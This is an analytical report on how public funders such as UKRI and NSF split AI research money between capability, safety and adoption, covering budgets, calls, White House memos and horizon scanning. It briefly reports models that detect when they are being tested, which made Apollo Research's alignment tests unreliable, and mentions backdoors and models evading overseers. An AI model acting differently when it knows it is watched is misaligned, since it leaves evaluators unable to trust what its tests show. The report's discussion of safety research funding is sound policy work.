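# How Public Research Funders Choose Between AI Capability, Safety and Adoption

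## The funders, the three goals and what a trade-off between them is

A public research funder spends government money on research and on putting research to use. Most rich countries have several, and nearly all of them now pay for work on artificial intelligence. Some of the money goes to capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Some goes to safety research, which aims to reduce the harm AI systems may do by finding ways to understand, test, secure or control them. The rest goes to adoption, which means helping firms, public services and other sciences use AI that already exists.

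The three goals can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers only research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" leaves room for projects that do both. A funder with a fixed budget still divides it among the three goals, even if nobody there describes the decision that way.

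Ministries, research councils and mission agencies make most of the decisions about how to divide the funding. A ministry sets policy and holds the budget; in the United Kingdom that is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A research council mostly chooses among proposals that researchers have devised themselves. The British council closest to AI is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The nearest American equivalent is the National Science Foundation (NSF). A mission agency funds research for a set purpose, as the US Department of Energy does for energy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency does for defence. In the European Union, the European Commission acts as the ministry, and its agencies run most of the funding competitions.

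### From the budget to the grant

Britain's public research money can be traced most of the way to its final use. In the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets for several years, the government promised £86 billion for public research and development between 2026 and 2030. DSIT received £58.5 billion of this and passed £38.6 billion to UKRI. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* divides that money into four "buckets": £14.5 billion for curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion for government and societal priorities, £7.4 billion for innovative companies, and £8.4 billion for facilities, skills and other shared needs. Two of the buckets have separate lines for AI, with £1,133 million under government priorities and £452 million under companies. Together these are about 4 per cent of UKRI's money.

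Each of those lines is a budget envelope, a sum that a funder fixes for a purpose before choosing any projects. Both are labelled for AI. The company line leans towards commercial use, but neither includes a specific amount for safety or capability. Wonkhe's *The great UKRI budget shake-up*, a commentary from a British higher-education policy site, calls budget allocation UKRI's most powerful tool for shaping research. If so, UKRI makes much of the choice before any researcher writes a proposal.

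Funders next publish a strategy, as UKRI first did for AI in February 2026, and then issue calls for proposals based on it. On 11 August 2026 UKRI opened a call on explainable AI, which tries to give people usable reasons for what an AI system does. The call, UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, offers up to £10 million over two years. A project may cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays 80 per cent (up to £482,000) and the university pays the rest. UKERC's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), an entry in a register of funding calls, gives the total as £12.05 million, which is the full cost of twenty projects of the maximum size.

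Applicants do much of the work of choosing the twenty or so projects through distributed peer review. Each team reads and scores rival proposals, each proposal gets up to eight reviews, and the scores produce a ranking without a panel meeting. UKRI makes the final decision and may depart from the ranking to get a better mix of projects. In the United States, according to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, programme officers choose outside experts to judge each proposal on intellectual merit (what it would add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what it would do for society). NSF then weighs other factors, such as whether a promising new field needs more people, and, like UKRI, makes the final decision itself.

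Winning British projects start on 1 February 2027. The teams answer a survey after three months and report at the end of each year, and EPSRC publishes the results of the competition. Much later, officials may carry out a portfolio review, examining everything a funder supports to judge the balance between areas. They must then decide how to label each grant, which is surprisingly hard for some grants.

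### One grant under three headings

Ziyu Yao, a computer scientist at George Mason University, holds a five-year, $674,100 NSF grant for research on mechanistic interpretability, which traces the computation inside a model to find out why it does what it does. Most evaluators judge only the model's answers. According to the university's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* (2026), Yao's team will study how models that write software apply the rules of a programming language, recall what pieces of code mean, and reason their way to a program. The team will also build a framework in which AI does much of the experimental work, because today's models are too large for the older manual methods.

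An official could easily classify this project as safety research, since it aims to understand systems that people already rely on. It also fits capability, because Yao wants the findings to improve coding models and asks, "Can interpretability actually help us build better AI systems?" Adoption is the loosest fit, because the project will not deploy anything. Still, a company that can see why a model wrote a given line of code has better grounds for using the model, and funders make this argument themselves. In its £10 million explainable-AI call, UKRI argues that worries about transparency, safety and bias have become barriers to deployment. It also expects the research to advance safety and underpin the next generation of the technology, so the call covers all three goals.

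Some evidence supports the promises. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of people acting on interpretability findings. Robotics researchers improved capability by estimating which training examples were harmful and removing them, which gave state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data. Others improved safety by disturbing a model's internal representations during training, which removed backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Interpretability could also help adoption, since a radiologist has to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features. But Orgad and colleagues concede that such successes are a small part of the literature, and that plain prompting and further training often steer a model better than interpretability methods do. The three labels are therefore less reliable as forecasts than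 as statements of aim.

The choice of label affects how much a funder appears to spend on each goal. Counting Yao's $674,100 grant in full under each of the three goals makes it look like $2,022,300 of spending. Splitting it evenly gives each goal $224,700. Filing it by main purpose puts the full amount under either safety or capability, depending on who reads the abstract. None of these rules is wrong, but a funder's totals are meaningful only if it publishes the rule it used.

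### How the goals compete, and how they spill over

The simpler relation between the goals is competition for money, researchers and computing power. A pound that UKRI spends on explainability is not available for a hospital trial of existing software. Researchers are scarce, and one who understands the insides of a large model is useful both to a safety project and to a company building the next model. Computing power is scarce too. When NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for a shared platform on which academics could look inside large models, it said that academia lacked this kind of access at the time, partly because the models often exceed 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Companies may give capability research much more computing power than safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI progress, borrows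 a scenario which assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety.

A spillover is the effect, good or bad, that work funded under one goal has on another. For example, safety research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, should help adoption, because Bengio and colleagues count doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to using them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, doubts that this happens by itself. It argues in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the US government on the direction of its AI research, that a safer system is not necessarily a usable one and that federal research plans had leaned too far towards preventing harm.

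The most disputed spillover runs from capability to safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the argument for this spillover and then disputes it. On this view, safety researchers need capable models to study, because results from early work on weak models may not carry over to strong ones. Strong models can also do some of the safety research themselves. If both points hold, slowing capability research also slows safety research, and a funder that cares about safety has less reason to hold back capability money.

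Their reply is about time. Suppose AI development runs twice as fast. Each generation of models is then replaced in half the time, and researchers have half as long to learn from it. A formula shows how much this concedes to the other side. Let v be the speed at which capability rises, in levels per month, and let s be the safety knowledge that researchers gain per month when the best models stand at level c. When the frontier reaches level C, the stock of safety knowledge K is

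K(C) = ∫ s(c) / v(c) dc, from 0 to C.

The argument for speed is that better models raise s by making safety research more productive. Even if this is true, doubling v still halves K at every level, whatever the shape of s, because researchers learn as much per month from a model at level c on either path but have half as many months. This reply fails only if haste itself raises s, for example because a race increases safety budgets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, since fierce competition pulls people and AI labour towards capability. Automation may not help much either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that AI could speed up safety research less than capability research, because progress in safety is harder to measure.

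Going slower can also add danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each level, which lowers the danger per month, but it also spends more months at that level, and the danger adds up month by month. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger. The dispute is also somewhat remote for a public funder. Bengio and colleagues expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, and a research council's grants are so small by comparison that they can hardly change v, though they could plausibly change s.

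The reverse worry is that safety findings speed up capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such effects capabilities externalities. It recommends that researchers measure whether their safety method also raises general performance, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, and prefer methods that improve safety while leaving general performance about the same. By that standard, Yao's hope of better coding models counts against the project, though it is presumably part of the project's appeal to NSF.

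*Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on many safety tests rise when a model simply gets more capable, so a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. It is also hard to predict which tests have this flaw, so a reviewer choosing among proposals cannot tell from a research plan alone how much a safety project will increase capability.

### Why public money at all, and for which goal

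The usual justification for public funding is additionality, the degree to which public money pays for work that would not otherwise happen. *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, puts private AI investment by US firms in 2024 at $109.1 billion. It argues that some research, such as interpretability, is still underfunded because it lacks a commercial reward or because no firm has a reason to publish it. In Britain, DSIT estimates that each public pound spent on research and development draws in £2 of private money on average. That average covers all research, so it cannot show whether safety, capability or adoption draws in more.

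Public funders support capability research that companies neglect, so the work does not divide neatly into capability paid for by companies and safety paid for by the public. The C2D3's *Coordinated call* notice, from a data science centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an EPSRC competition for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, worth up to £40 million over six years, in areas that commercial laboratories avoid as too early or too risky. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* page lists a first research grant costing up to £7.5 million over 18 months and a training grant of up to £1.9 million. To limit its risk, the funder will provide up to £32 million more only if the laboratory passes a review.

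Private money also funds safety research. Companies study the internal workings of their own models, and Orgad and colleagues note that Anthropic did so in a safety audit of its model Claude. Philanthropists fund safety research too, such as Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme, which concentrates on deceptive behaviour in models. Private commitments can be fragile, though. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its secured computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, then disbanded the team in 2024. The company broke the promise, according to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Under any of the three goals, additionality therefore gives a funder a reason to avoid work that others would pay for anyway, but it does not measure how much the next neglected safety project is worth compared with the next neglected capability project.

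UKRI does ask about additionality in its explainable-AI call, but narrowly. Applicants must explain why other funding routes would not support their idea, and the examples given are other UKRI schemes. The call does not mention whether a company might have paid for the work.

### A test for trade-offs

A trade-off exists whenever more for one goal means less for another. Whether anyone can see it is a separate matter. A method of dividing money shows a trade-off if it meets three conditions:

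1. The funder sets rival uses of the same money side by side.
2. The funder states what it gives up by choosing as it does.
3. The funder leaves a record of the choice that the public can read.

The conditions concern openness, not wisdom. A funder could meet all three and still divide its money badly, or meet none and be lucky.

The explainable-AI call meets at most one of them. Its applicants compete with each other, but every proposal is about explainability, and reviewers don't weigh a safety gain against a capability gain or faster adoption in any of the five assessment areas. UKRI explains why it is backing explainability but names no other use for the £10 million. The results will be public. UKRI's public budget table allows a comparison between fields, with £1,584 million for AI, £1,013 million for quantum technologies and £1,508 million for life sciences, but it divides the AI budget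 only between government priorities and companies.

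## Government directives and budget envelopes

UKRI fixed its AI budget lines in December 2025, almost eight months before it invited proposals on explainable AI. Ministers and senior officials have usually decided both the subject and the amount of funding before researchers compete for it. The White House issues written priorities without attaching amounts. The British government publishes amounts but gives little detail on how they are split between capability, safety and adoption.

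### The White House memo and who controls the money

Two White House offices send federal agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities each year: the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget request, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Earlier administrations usually sent the memo in August, according to FABBS's *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025), a notice from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. At that time, agencies are preparing the budget proposals they will send to OMB. The president then sends Congress a single request, and agencies such as NSF don't know how much they can spend until Congress passes the spending laws.

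Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, and Russell Vought, who directs OMB, signed the memo for fiscal year 2028 on 21 July 2026, more than fourteen months before that year begins. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) asks agencies to take account of the priorities "as appropriate" and to make room for favoured fields "within budget guidance levels", the limits that OMB sets separately. A priority therefore brings no new money, and an agency that wants to do more of one thing has to request less of another.

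The Biden White House was blunter about this in its memo for fiscal year 2025, which CNAS (2023) published with notes. The White House warned that "clear choices will be required given constrained discretionary funding caps" and asked each agency for an addendum showing how each level of its request addressed the priorities. Such an addendum comes close to a statement of trade-offs, though agencies would have written it for OMB, not the public.

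Congress can ignore the White House's research priorities because it sets federal research budgets, as McKenzie (2025) points out in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*. Congress may also provide less money than it has authorised. CNAS noted that NSF received about $9.9 billion in 2023, when Congress had authorised $11.9 billion. Axios (2023) reported that the White House was asking agencies for "trustworthy, powerful advanced AI systems" in a year when Congress was on track to underfund them. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and McKenzie's news service has since reported that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, want modest increases for NSF. The funding deadline is 11 December. The White House set its AI priorities for that year more than fourteen months ago, and there is still no final budget to fund them.

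An administration's stated priorities also do not always match its spending. McKenzie contrasts the 2027 memo's call to strengthen Antarctic research infrastructure with the administration's earlier decision to defund NSF's construction budget. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, conclude that the memo will not directly influence federal spending. It influences spending indirectly, by shaping what agencies ask for and giving officials something to cite when they defend a programme at OMB. The memo also records what an administration thinks worth naming, and *White House Releases R&D Priorities for Its Next Budget Request*, an older report from the American Institute of Physics, treats the differences between memos as evidence of this.

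### Two memos, ten months apart

*Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), issued on 23 September 2025, lists AI first under the first of its five priorities. Its AI paragraph emphasises four areas of fundamental research. Two are capability research: advances in the architecture of AI systems, and techniques that need less data or perform better. The other two are safety research. One is "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", or roughly how well people can understand a system, keep it within limits and direct its behaviour. The other is adversarial robustness, resilience and security, or how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail.

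The same paragraph then covers applications in scientific discovery, nuclear energy, quantum science, space and robotics, which are mostly adoption. It ends with better ways of measuring the reliability, accuracy and robustness of AI, and with datasets for training models. It includes all three goals, but Vought and Kratsios do not rank them, attach money to them or say what an agency should do if it can afford only one.

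The memo for fiscal year 2028 is fourteen pages long, and almost all of its AI text concerns AI as a tool for other sciences. It rests on the Genesis Mission, a government-wide programme that is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade by using AI. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to fund four kinds of work:

- research that uses AI as a new instrument of discovery, and not just to speed up existing methods;
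- foundation models (large, adaptable AI models) for particular scientific fields;
- scientific data fit for training and running AI;
- laboratories and instruments in which AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results.

The White House dropped interpretability, controllability, steerability, adversarial robustness and the evaluation of AI systems, along with the call for new AI architectures. This removed both capability and safety research on AI itself, but kept the use of AI in science.

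Kratsios and Vought explain that the Genesis Mission avoids "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", and that agencies should favour work that industry is unlikely to do by itself. This additionality argument is a good reason to leave new architectures to companies, but a much weaker reason to leave interpretability to them, since CNAS had described it as underfunded because it lacks a commercial reward. An agency could even quote the preference for work industry is unlikely to do in support of an interpretability programme. But it would have to make that case itself, whereas the year before it could have pointed to the list.

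The most natural reading of the omission is that in July 2026 the White House no longer counted research on understanding and controlling AI among the work it most wanted agencies to request funding for, though this is a matter of judgement. A change of format could account for some of the missing detail. The 2028 memo is an annex to a wider report on reforming American science, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, and is organised differently from its predecessor. Advanced communications networks also lost the paragraph they had in 2025. But the memo covers topological states of matter, catalysis and post-quantum cryptography, so lack of space cannot explain the omission.

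That does not show that the government has stopped paying for such research. Neither memo contains a budget for AI, Congress has yet to consider the 2028 request, and work that began earlier continues, including interpretability research under Yao's five-year NSF grant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has also kept publishing. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, lists CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. However, AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned after three months.

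The firmest demands in the 2028 memo concern how agencies fund research, not which AI topics they choose. Agencies with at least $3 billion in research money for fiscal 2026 had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to send the White House an action plan. The plans cover changes such as longer grants, "golden tickets" that let one reviewer back an unconventional proposal, and more cost-sharing with industry. Kratsios and Vought expressly excluded the content of the 2028 budget from the plans.

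Each agency must state in its budget submission what percentage of its research portfolio is basic research, applied research or development. An agency that wants to substantially expand later-stage development must also explain why the work would not happen without federal support. OMB could ask the same two questions about capability, safety and adoption. Agencies would first need a rule for labelling projects such as Yao's, but they already have to classify every project as basic, applied or development, and some of those decisions are probably nearly as difficult.

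### The research clauses of the AI Action Plan

The 2027 list of safety topics came from *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, two months before that memo. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan has 103 recommendations for federal agencies, and several are instructions about what research to fund.

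The recommendation on capability, under "Advance the Science of AI", is that agencies should prioritise theoretical, computational and experimental research that leads to new paradigms and advances what AI can do. The next heading, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", has three recommendations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency should launch a technology programme on these subjects with CAISI and NSF. OSTP should make them a priority in a forthcoming national plan for AI research. Several departments should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

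A third group of clauses concerns evaluation. The plan calls on NIST, the national standards institute that houses CAISI, to help agencies test AI for their own purposes, and on the Department of Energy and NSF to build testbeds, secure settings where researchers can try out AI systems and bring them to market. For adoption in science, it recommends automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. In the wider economy, according to the plan, the bottleneck is no longer the supply of models and tools but their slow uptake in large organisations, which it attributes partly to distrust of the technology.

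The White House argues for the safety research on the same ground. It concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. Breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". This treats safety as a means to adoption, which helps explain why a plan whose declared aim is to win a race includes interpretability. The argument supports research into how a model might evade its overseers, which has an obvious military use, but not research into harms that would not put off any buyer.

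None of these clauses specifies a sum, so the plan shows its priorities but not what they cost. The Wilson Center's audit found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven recommendations and partly carried out 54. Nine were still in progress, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. Departments made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less on those that needed money from Congress or co-operation from others. One research clause, on adoption, did receive substantial funding. NSF announced a $400 million network of remotely programmable laboratories, with $380 million from its own budget. The Wilson Center reports no comparable sum for interpretability, control or robustness.

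### Britain's four buckets

The British government's October 2025 plans for public research set three priorities, which became the first three of UKRI's four funding buckets. UKRI added the fourth, for foundations such as facilities and training. UKRI's documents now name a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, instead of DSIT, as the source of the £38.6 billion allocation.

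UKRI gives the split for the first year, 2026 to 2027, in its delivery plan:

| Bucket | 2026–27 (£ million) | Share of the whole budget | Share with foundations spread across the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Strategic priorities | 1,924 | 20.9% | 26.7% |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 17.8% | 22.7% |
| Foundations | 2,004 | 21.7% | – |

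Both columns of percentages describe the same budget. UKRI uses the 50.6 per cent figure in a diagram published in March 2026, reasoning that facilities and training support the other three buckets in proportion to their size. That is defensible, but it lets UKRI say that about half its money goes to curiosity-driven research when the bucket with that name receives two-fifths of the budget.

The size of the curiosity-driven bucket overstates how much researchers decide through competition, because it includes block grants. English universities, rather than ministers, decide how to spend these grants on research. Research that scientists propose themselves and win in competition, which UKRI calls applicant-led, comes to £815 million in 2026 to 2027, or about 9 per cent of UKRI's budget. In the strategic and company buckets, UKRI chooses the subjects in line with government policy, and researchers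 apply within them.

UKRI's two AI budget lines are in its strategic and company buckets, where AI takes nearly 14 per cent of the first and about 6 per cent of the second. AI has no line under curiosity-driven research, where AI proposals compete with proposals on all other subjects. UKRI also says it will make significant further investments in AI through its other programmes. People outside UKRI therefore cannot tell how much it spends on AI in total, or on AI safety.

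The new model also moves decisions away from the separate councils. Each priority area now has one UKRI-wide programme under one senior official, where the councils used to run several. Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC, is responsible for AI. At the same time, UKRI stopped confirming each council's overall settlement, as Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported. Outsiders can now see much more easily how much UKRI has set aside for AI as a field, but it is harder for them to see how much EPSRC has to spend.

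### Six areas and one sum

UKRI published its first AI strategy, the *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework*, on 19 February 2026. The framework gives the funding aimed directly at the AI sector as "over £1.6 billion", although the AI total in its budget table is slightly lower. According to the UK government's press release for the launch, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, the sum includes work UKRI will do on behalf of DSIT, which may change as delivery plans are completed.

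In the framework, UKRI sets out six priority areas, each with outcomes it wants to see by 2031. The table lists each area with UKRI's commitments for 2026 to 2027 and the goal it mainly serves. The goals are judged from the wording, since UKRI does not use the labels capability, safety and adoption.

| Priority area | Main outcomes by 2031 | Main goal | Commitments for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
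| Technology development and future foundations | A global lead in explainable, agentic, edge and sustainable AI; a stronger British AI industry | Capability | New laboratories for fundamental AI research |
| AI transforming research | Faster and more reproducible science; fair access to AI tools and data | Adoption | AI training within reach of at least 90% of UKRI-funded postgraduates |
| Skills and talent | More technical experts; recognised careers for research software engineers and ethics specialists | All three | Fellowships; skills in AI hardware and chip design |
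| Innovation and adoption | Productivity gains across industry; quicker and cheaper deployment in health, food and energy | Adoption | Help for early-stage AI firms and hardware makers |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI | Assured systems at work in regulated sectors; shared leadership on global standards | Safety and adoption | Responsible-AI training for small firms |
| Data and infrastructure | Greener computing; reusable datasets that respect privacy | All three | At least four new supercomputing services |

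No published document divides the £1.6 billion among the six areas. UKRI promised in the framework that it would "shortly publish a delivery plan". The plan it published in July 2026 covers the whole organisation and gives examples for each area, but no sums. UKRI does not seem to have published a separate delivery plan for AI. The only official split is by bucket, which cuts across the areas because UKRI says they run through all its goals. The budget table would look the same whether the £1,133 million for strategic priorities went mostly to trustworthy AI or mostly to supercomputers.

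When UKRI launched its AI strategy, it named three sums that the strategy would help to deliver, which were up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for cloud computing for researchers, and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge. Government departments had announced all three before the strategy existed. Together they come to up to £423 million, all for science and infrastructure. UKRI named no sum at the launch for responsible and trustworthy AI. It has since also backed fundamental research with £60 million for two laboratories, one of them at University College London, according to *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, a notice from SES, a consortium of universities in southern England.

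Some of the outcomes would be easier to check than others. Under adoption, UKRI wants "measurable productivity gains" across the eight sectors of the government's Industrial Strategy, growth in regional clusters of firms, and less time and money spent on deploying AI in the National Health Service and in climate, food and energy systems. UKRI does not say how large the gains should be or what it will compare them with, but an evaluator in 2031 would know which areas to examine and which direction of change counts as success.

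The trustworthy-AI outcomes are harder to use. One is that "policy, regulation and public trust are adapted to an AI-enabled world" with stronger evidence behind them, and it is hard to imagine a finding in 2031 that would show UKRI had failed. Another, that Britain will be a co-leader on global standards for safer and greener AI, depends on what counts as a co-leader. The most concrete is that validated systems will operate in regulated sectors "with demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability". An evaluator could check that, but UKRI does not say how many systems or which sectors. It is also mainly an adoption outcome, since it describes AI systems in use.

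The framework contains very little on safety research in the narrower sense. In her foreword, Deane mentions alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) once, along with malicious use. UKRI later promises to support technical research on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation". None of the 2031 outcomes concerns better understanding or control of the most capable models, and UKRI's example for 2026 to 2027 is training for small firms. UKRI could reasonably reply that this is the job of Britain's AI Security Institute, which sits outside the framework.

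The Treasury funds the institute more visibly than UKRI funds its trustworthy-AI area. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute and an extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The announcement unusually gives figures for both testing AI and building it, but it does not explain why the institute got twice as much. Most of the other money the Treasury counts as AI security has different purposes: £165 million to counter biological threats, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure. This money largely pays for AI tools and other defences against outside threats, so much of it is adoption funding by purpose.

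### The quarrel over steering from the centre

Critics of the British model complain first that it is hard to follow. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, found it difficult to work out how curiosity-driven funding was changing. It pointed to the main block grant, which falls in 2027 to 2028 and then only partly recovers. CaSE could not tell whether UKRI was moving the money between buckets or cutting it, and wanted comparisons with earlier years.

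UKRI answered some of this. Its March 2026 diagram uses 2025 to 2026 figures to show how the old budget lines flow into the new buckets. In *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI's budget between 2026 and 2030*, its chief executive discusses what the changes would mean for researchers, particularly for curiosity-driven research, and acknowledges that the research community had been asking for more detail since December. In the delivery plan, UKRI promises to be clear about its allocation to curiosity-driven research and to protect it.

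UKRI defends steering by arguing that concentrating on outcomes lets it do fewer things with more focus, draw in private investment and act where markets fail. It also argues that it is the only public body in Britain that funds AI from skills and infrastructure through to finished technology, so it can connect work that councils would otherwise fund separately. This seems right for explainable AI, where a single programme can fund both the research and a hospital trial, and one official can notice that the trial depends on the research.

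But the argument supports co-ordination more than any particular division of the money. UKRI presents the autonomous-vehicle company Oxa as evidence that its buckets work together. Oxa began with applicant-led research that applied probability theory to robot navigation, and strategic and business funding came later. Critics could use the same history to argue for a larger applicant-led budget, since the research began without any official having to pick self-driving vehicles as a priority.

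Vought and Kratsios justify steering US research funding by accusing earlier governments of "unfocused" investment. In the 2028 memo they add that industry's share of national research funding has doubled in fifty years, that the growth in non-defence research has gone mainly to the life sciences, and that major breakthroughs have slowed. To correct this, they want agencies to use "gap maps" to compare their grants with the unsolved problems in each field, instead of starting from last year's pattern. AIP's list of that week's coverage includes a *Chronicle of Higher Education* article headed "Why scientists hate Trump's new plan to revamp research funding".

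For AI safety, the bigger problem is how quickly the priorities change. Kratsios and Vought recommend grants of five years or more because important results may take years to emerge, but their own list of AI topics lasted ten months. A university that hired interpretability researchers because of the September 2025 memo would have found no mention of their subject the following July. It might still get the money from NSF, which can fund a good proposal on any topic within its remit, and most researchers probably never read these memos. But agency budget officers do, and they decide which programmes to defend when money is short.

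## Horizon scanning, consultations and expert agendas

The topics in a White House memo or a UKRI strategy come partly from people whose job is to look ahead. Some funders use horizon scanning, an organised search for coming developments that should change what they fund. Governments also consult the public, and experts draw up their own research agendas. Most of this happens before officials set a budget, when they could still compare capability, safety and adoption freely.

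### How a scan works

A horizon scan begins with a question about a set period, such as which developments in AI a research council should prepare for over the next ten years. The team then collects signals, or early signs of change, such as a preprint with an odd result, a sudden rise in patents, or a start-up raising money in a field that barely existed a year earlier. The team records each signal with its source and a sentence on why it might matter.

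One signal from 2026 is that some AI models can tell when they are being tested. As Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus, the evaluation group Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Next the team sorts the signals into themes, and the choice of theme can settle the goal before anyone discusses it. The signal about test-aware models fits naturally with others about safety testing, but it would also fit a theme on how well AI agents understand their surroundings (capability) or on why hospitals hesitate to buy AI systems (adoption). Yao's grant raised the same labelling problem, but here it arises years earlier and usually out of public view.

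Experts then rate each theme's importance and its likelihood within the period. Many teams use a scale from one to five and multiply the two ratings. A theme with importance 5 and likelihood 2 scores 10, so it ranks below one with importance 4 and likelihood 3, which scores 12. The team usually recommends action on the high-scoring themes and puts important but unlikely ones on a watch list.

To keep senior or talkative members from dominating, some teams use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panel members rate the themes separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone the median rating, the spread and the reasons members gave, without names. Members may then change their ratings, and the process repeats until the ratings settle, often after two or three rounds.

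Suppose seven people rate the likelihood that models able to tell when they are being tested will make today's safety tests unreliable within five years. In the first round they answer 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, so the median is 3. The person who chose 5 explains that this has already happened in their own laboratory. In the second round the answers are 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the median is 4. The panel learned something if people moved because the explanation convinced them, but it only came closer to agreement if they moved because they disliked being out of step. The ratings would be the same in both cases.

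Finally, the team sends a short briefing to the officials who write calls for proposals, and these officials turn a theme into a scope, a budget and rules for applicants. Much of the reasoning and dissent can disappear at this point. The raters also judged only whether a development was important and likely, whereas the officials need to know whether money spent on it would do more good than money spent elsewhere.

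It is hard to find a public funder that has published every step of this process for AI, from the signals through the ratings to a particular call. In the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), OSTP commits the United States only to the first step, "ongoing, iterative, and forward-looking assessments" of emerging technologies. These will inform where the country competes for advantage, where it denies advantage to adversaries and where mutual restraint would serve it better. The passage gives no method, responsible agency or plan to publish the results.

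The strategy lists AI among the technologies whose consequences and timing are uncertain, because artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) could bring new threats as well as opportunities. The White House has already chosen to respond by leading in the technology, so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not catch the country by surprise. But the same uncertainty is an equally good reason to study how to control such a system, whoever builds it first. A scan can therefore identify a subject without settling whether to fund capability, safety or adoption.

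The strategy's list of critical technologies also shows how much the results depend on the question asked. The White House was listing technologies in which to lead. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, counts 15 areas and 12 subfields of AI, and finds no mention of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House does say that its lists are not comprehensive. A month earlier, Bengio and colleagues, who were listing dangers to reduce, had named the safety of open-weight models as one of three critical research priorities.

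### A score for safety research

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to tell funders which kinds of AI safety research would reduce the most risk for the money. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did. About half of those who described themselves were academics, and most of the others worked for companies or non-profits. Only one gave government as their main employer.

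Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from one to five. The importance statement was that solving an area's core problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. UKRI's explainable-AI call is similar in size and length, so the tractability question is realistic for a funder.

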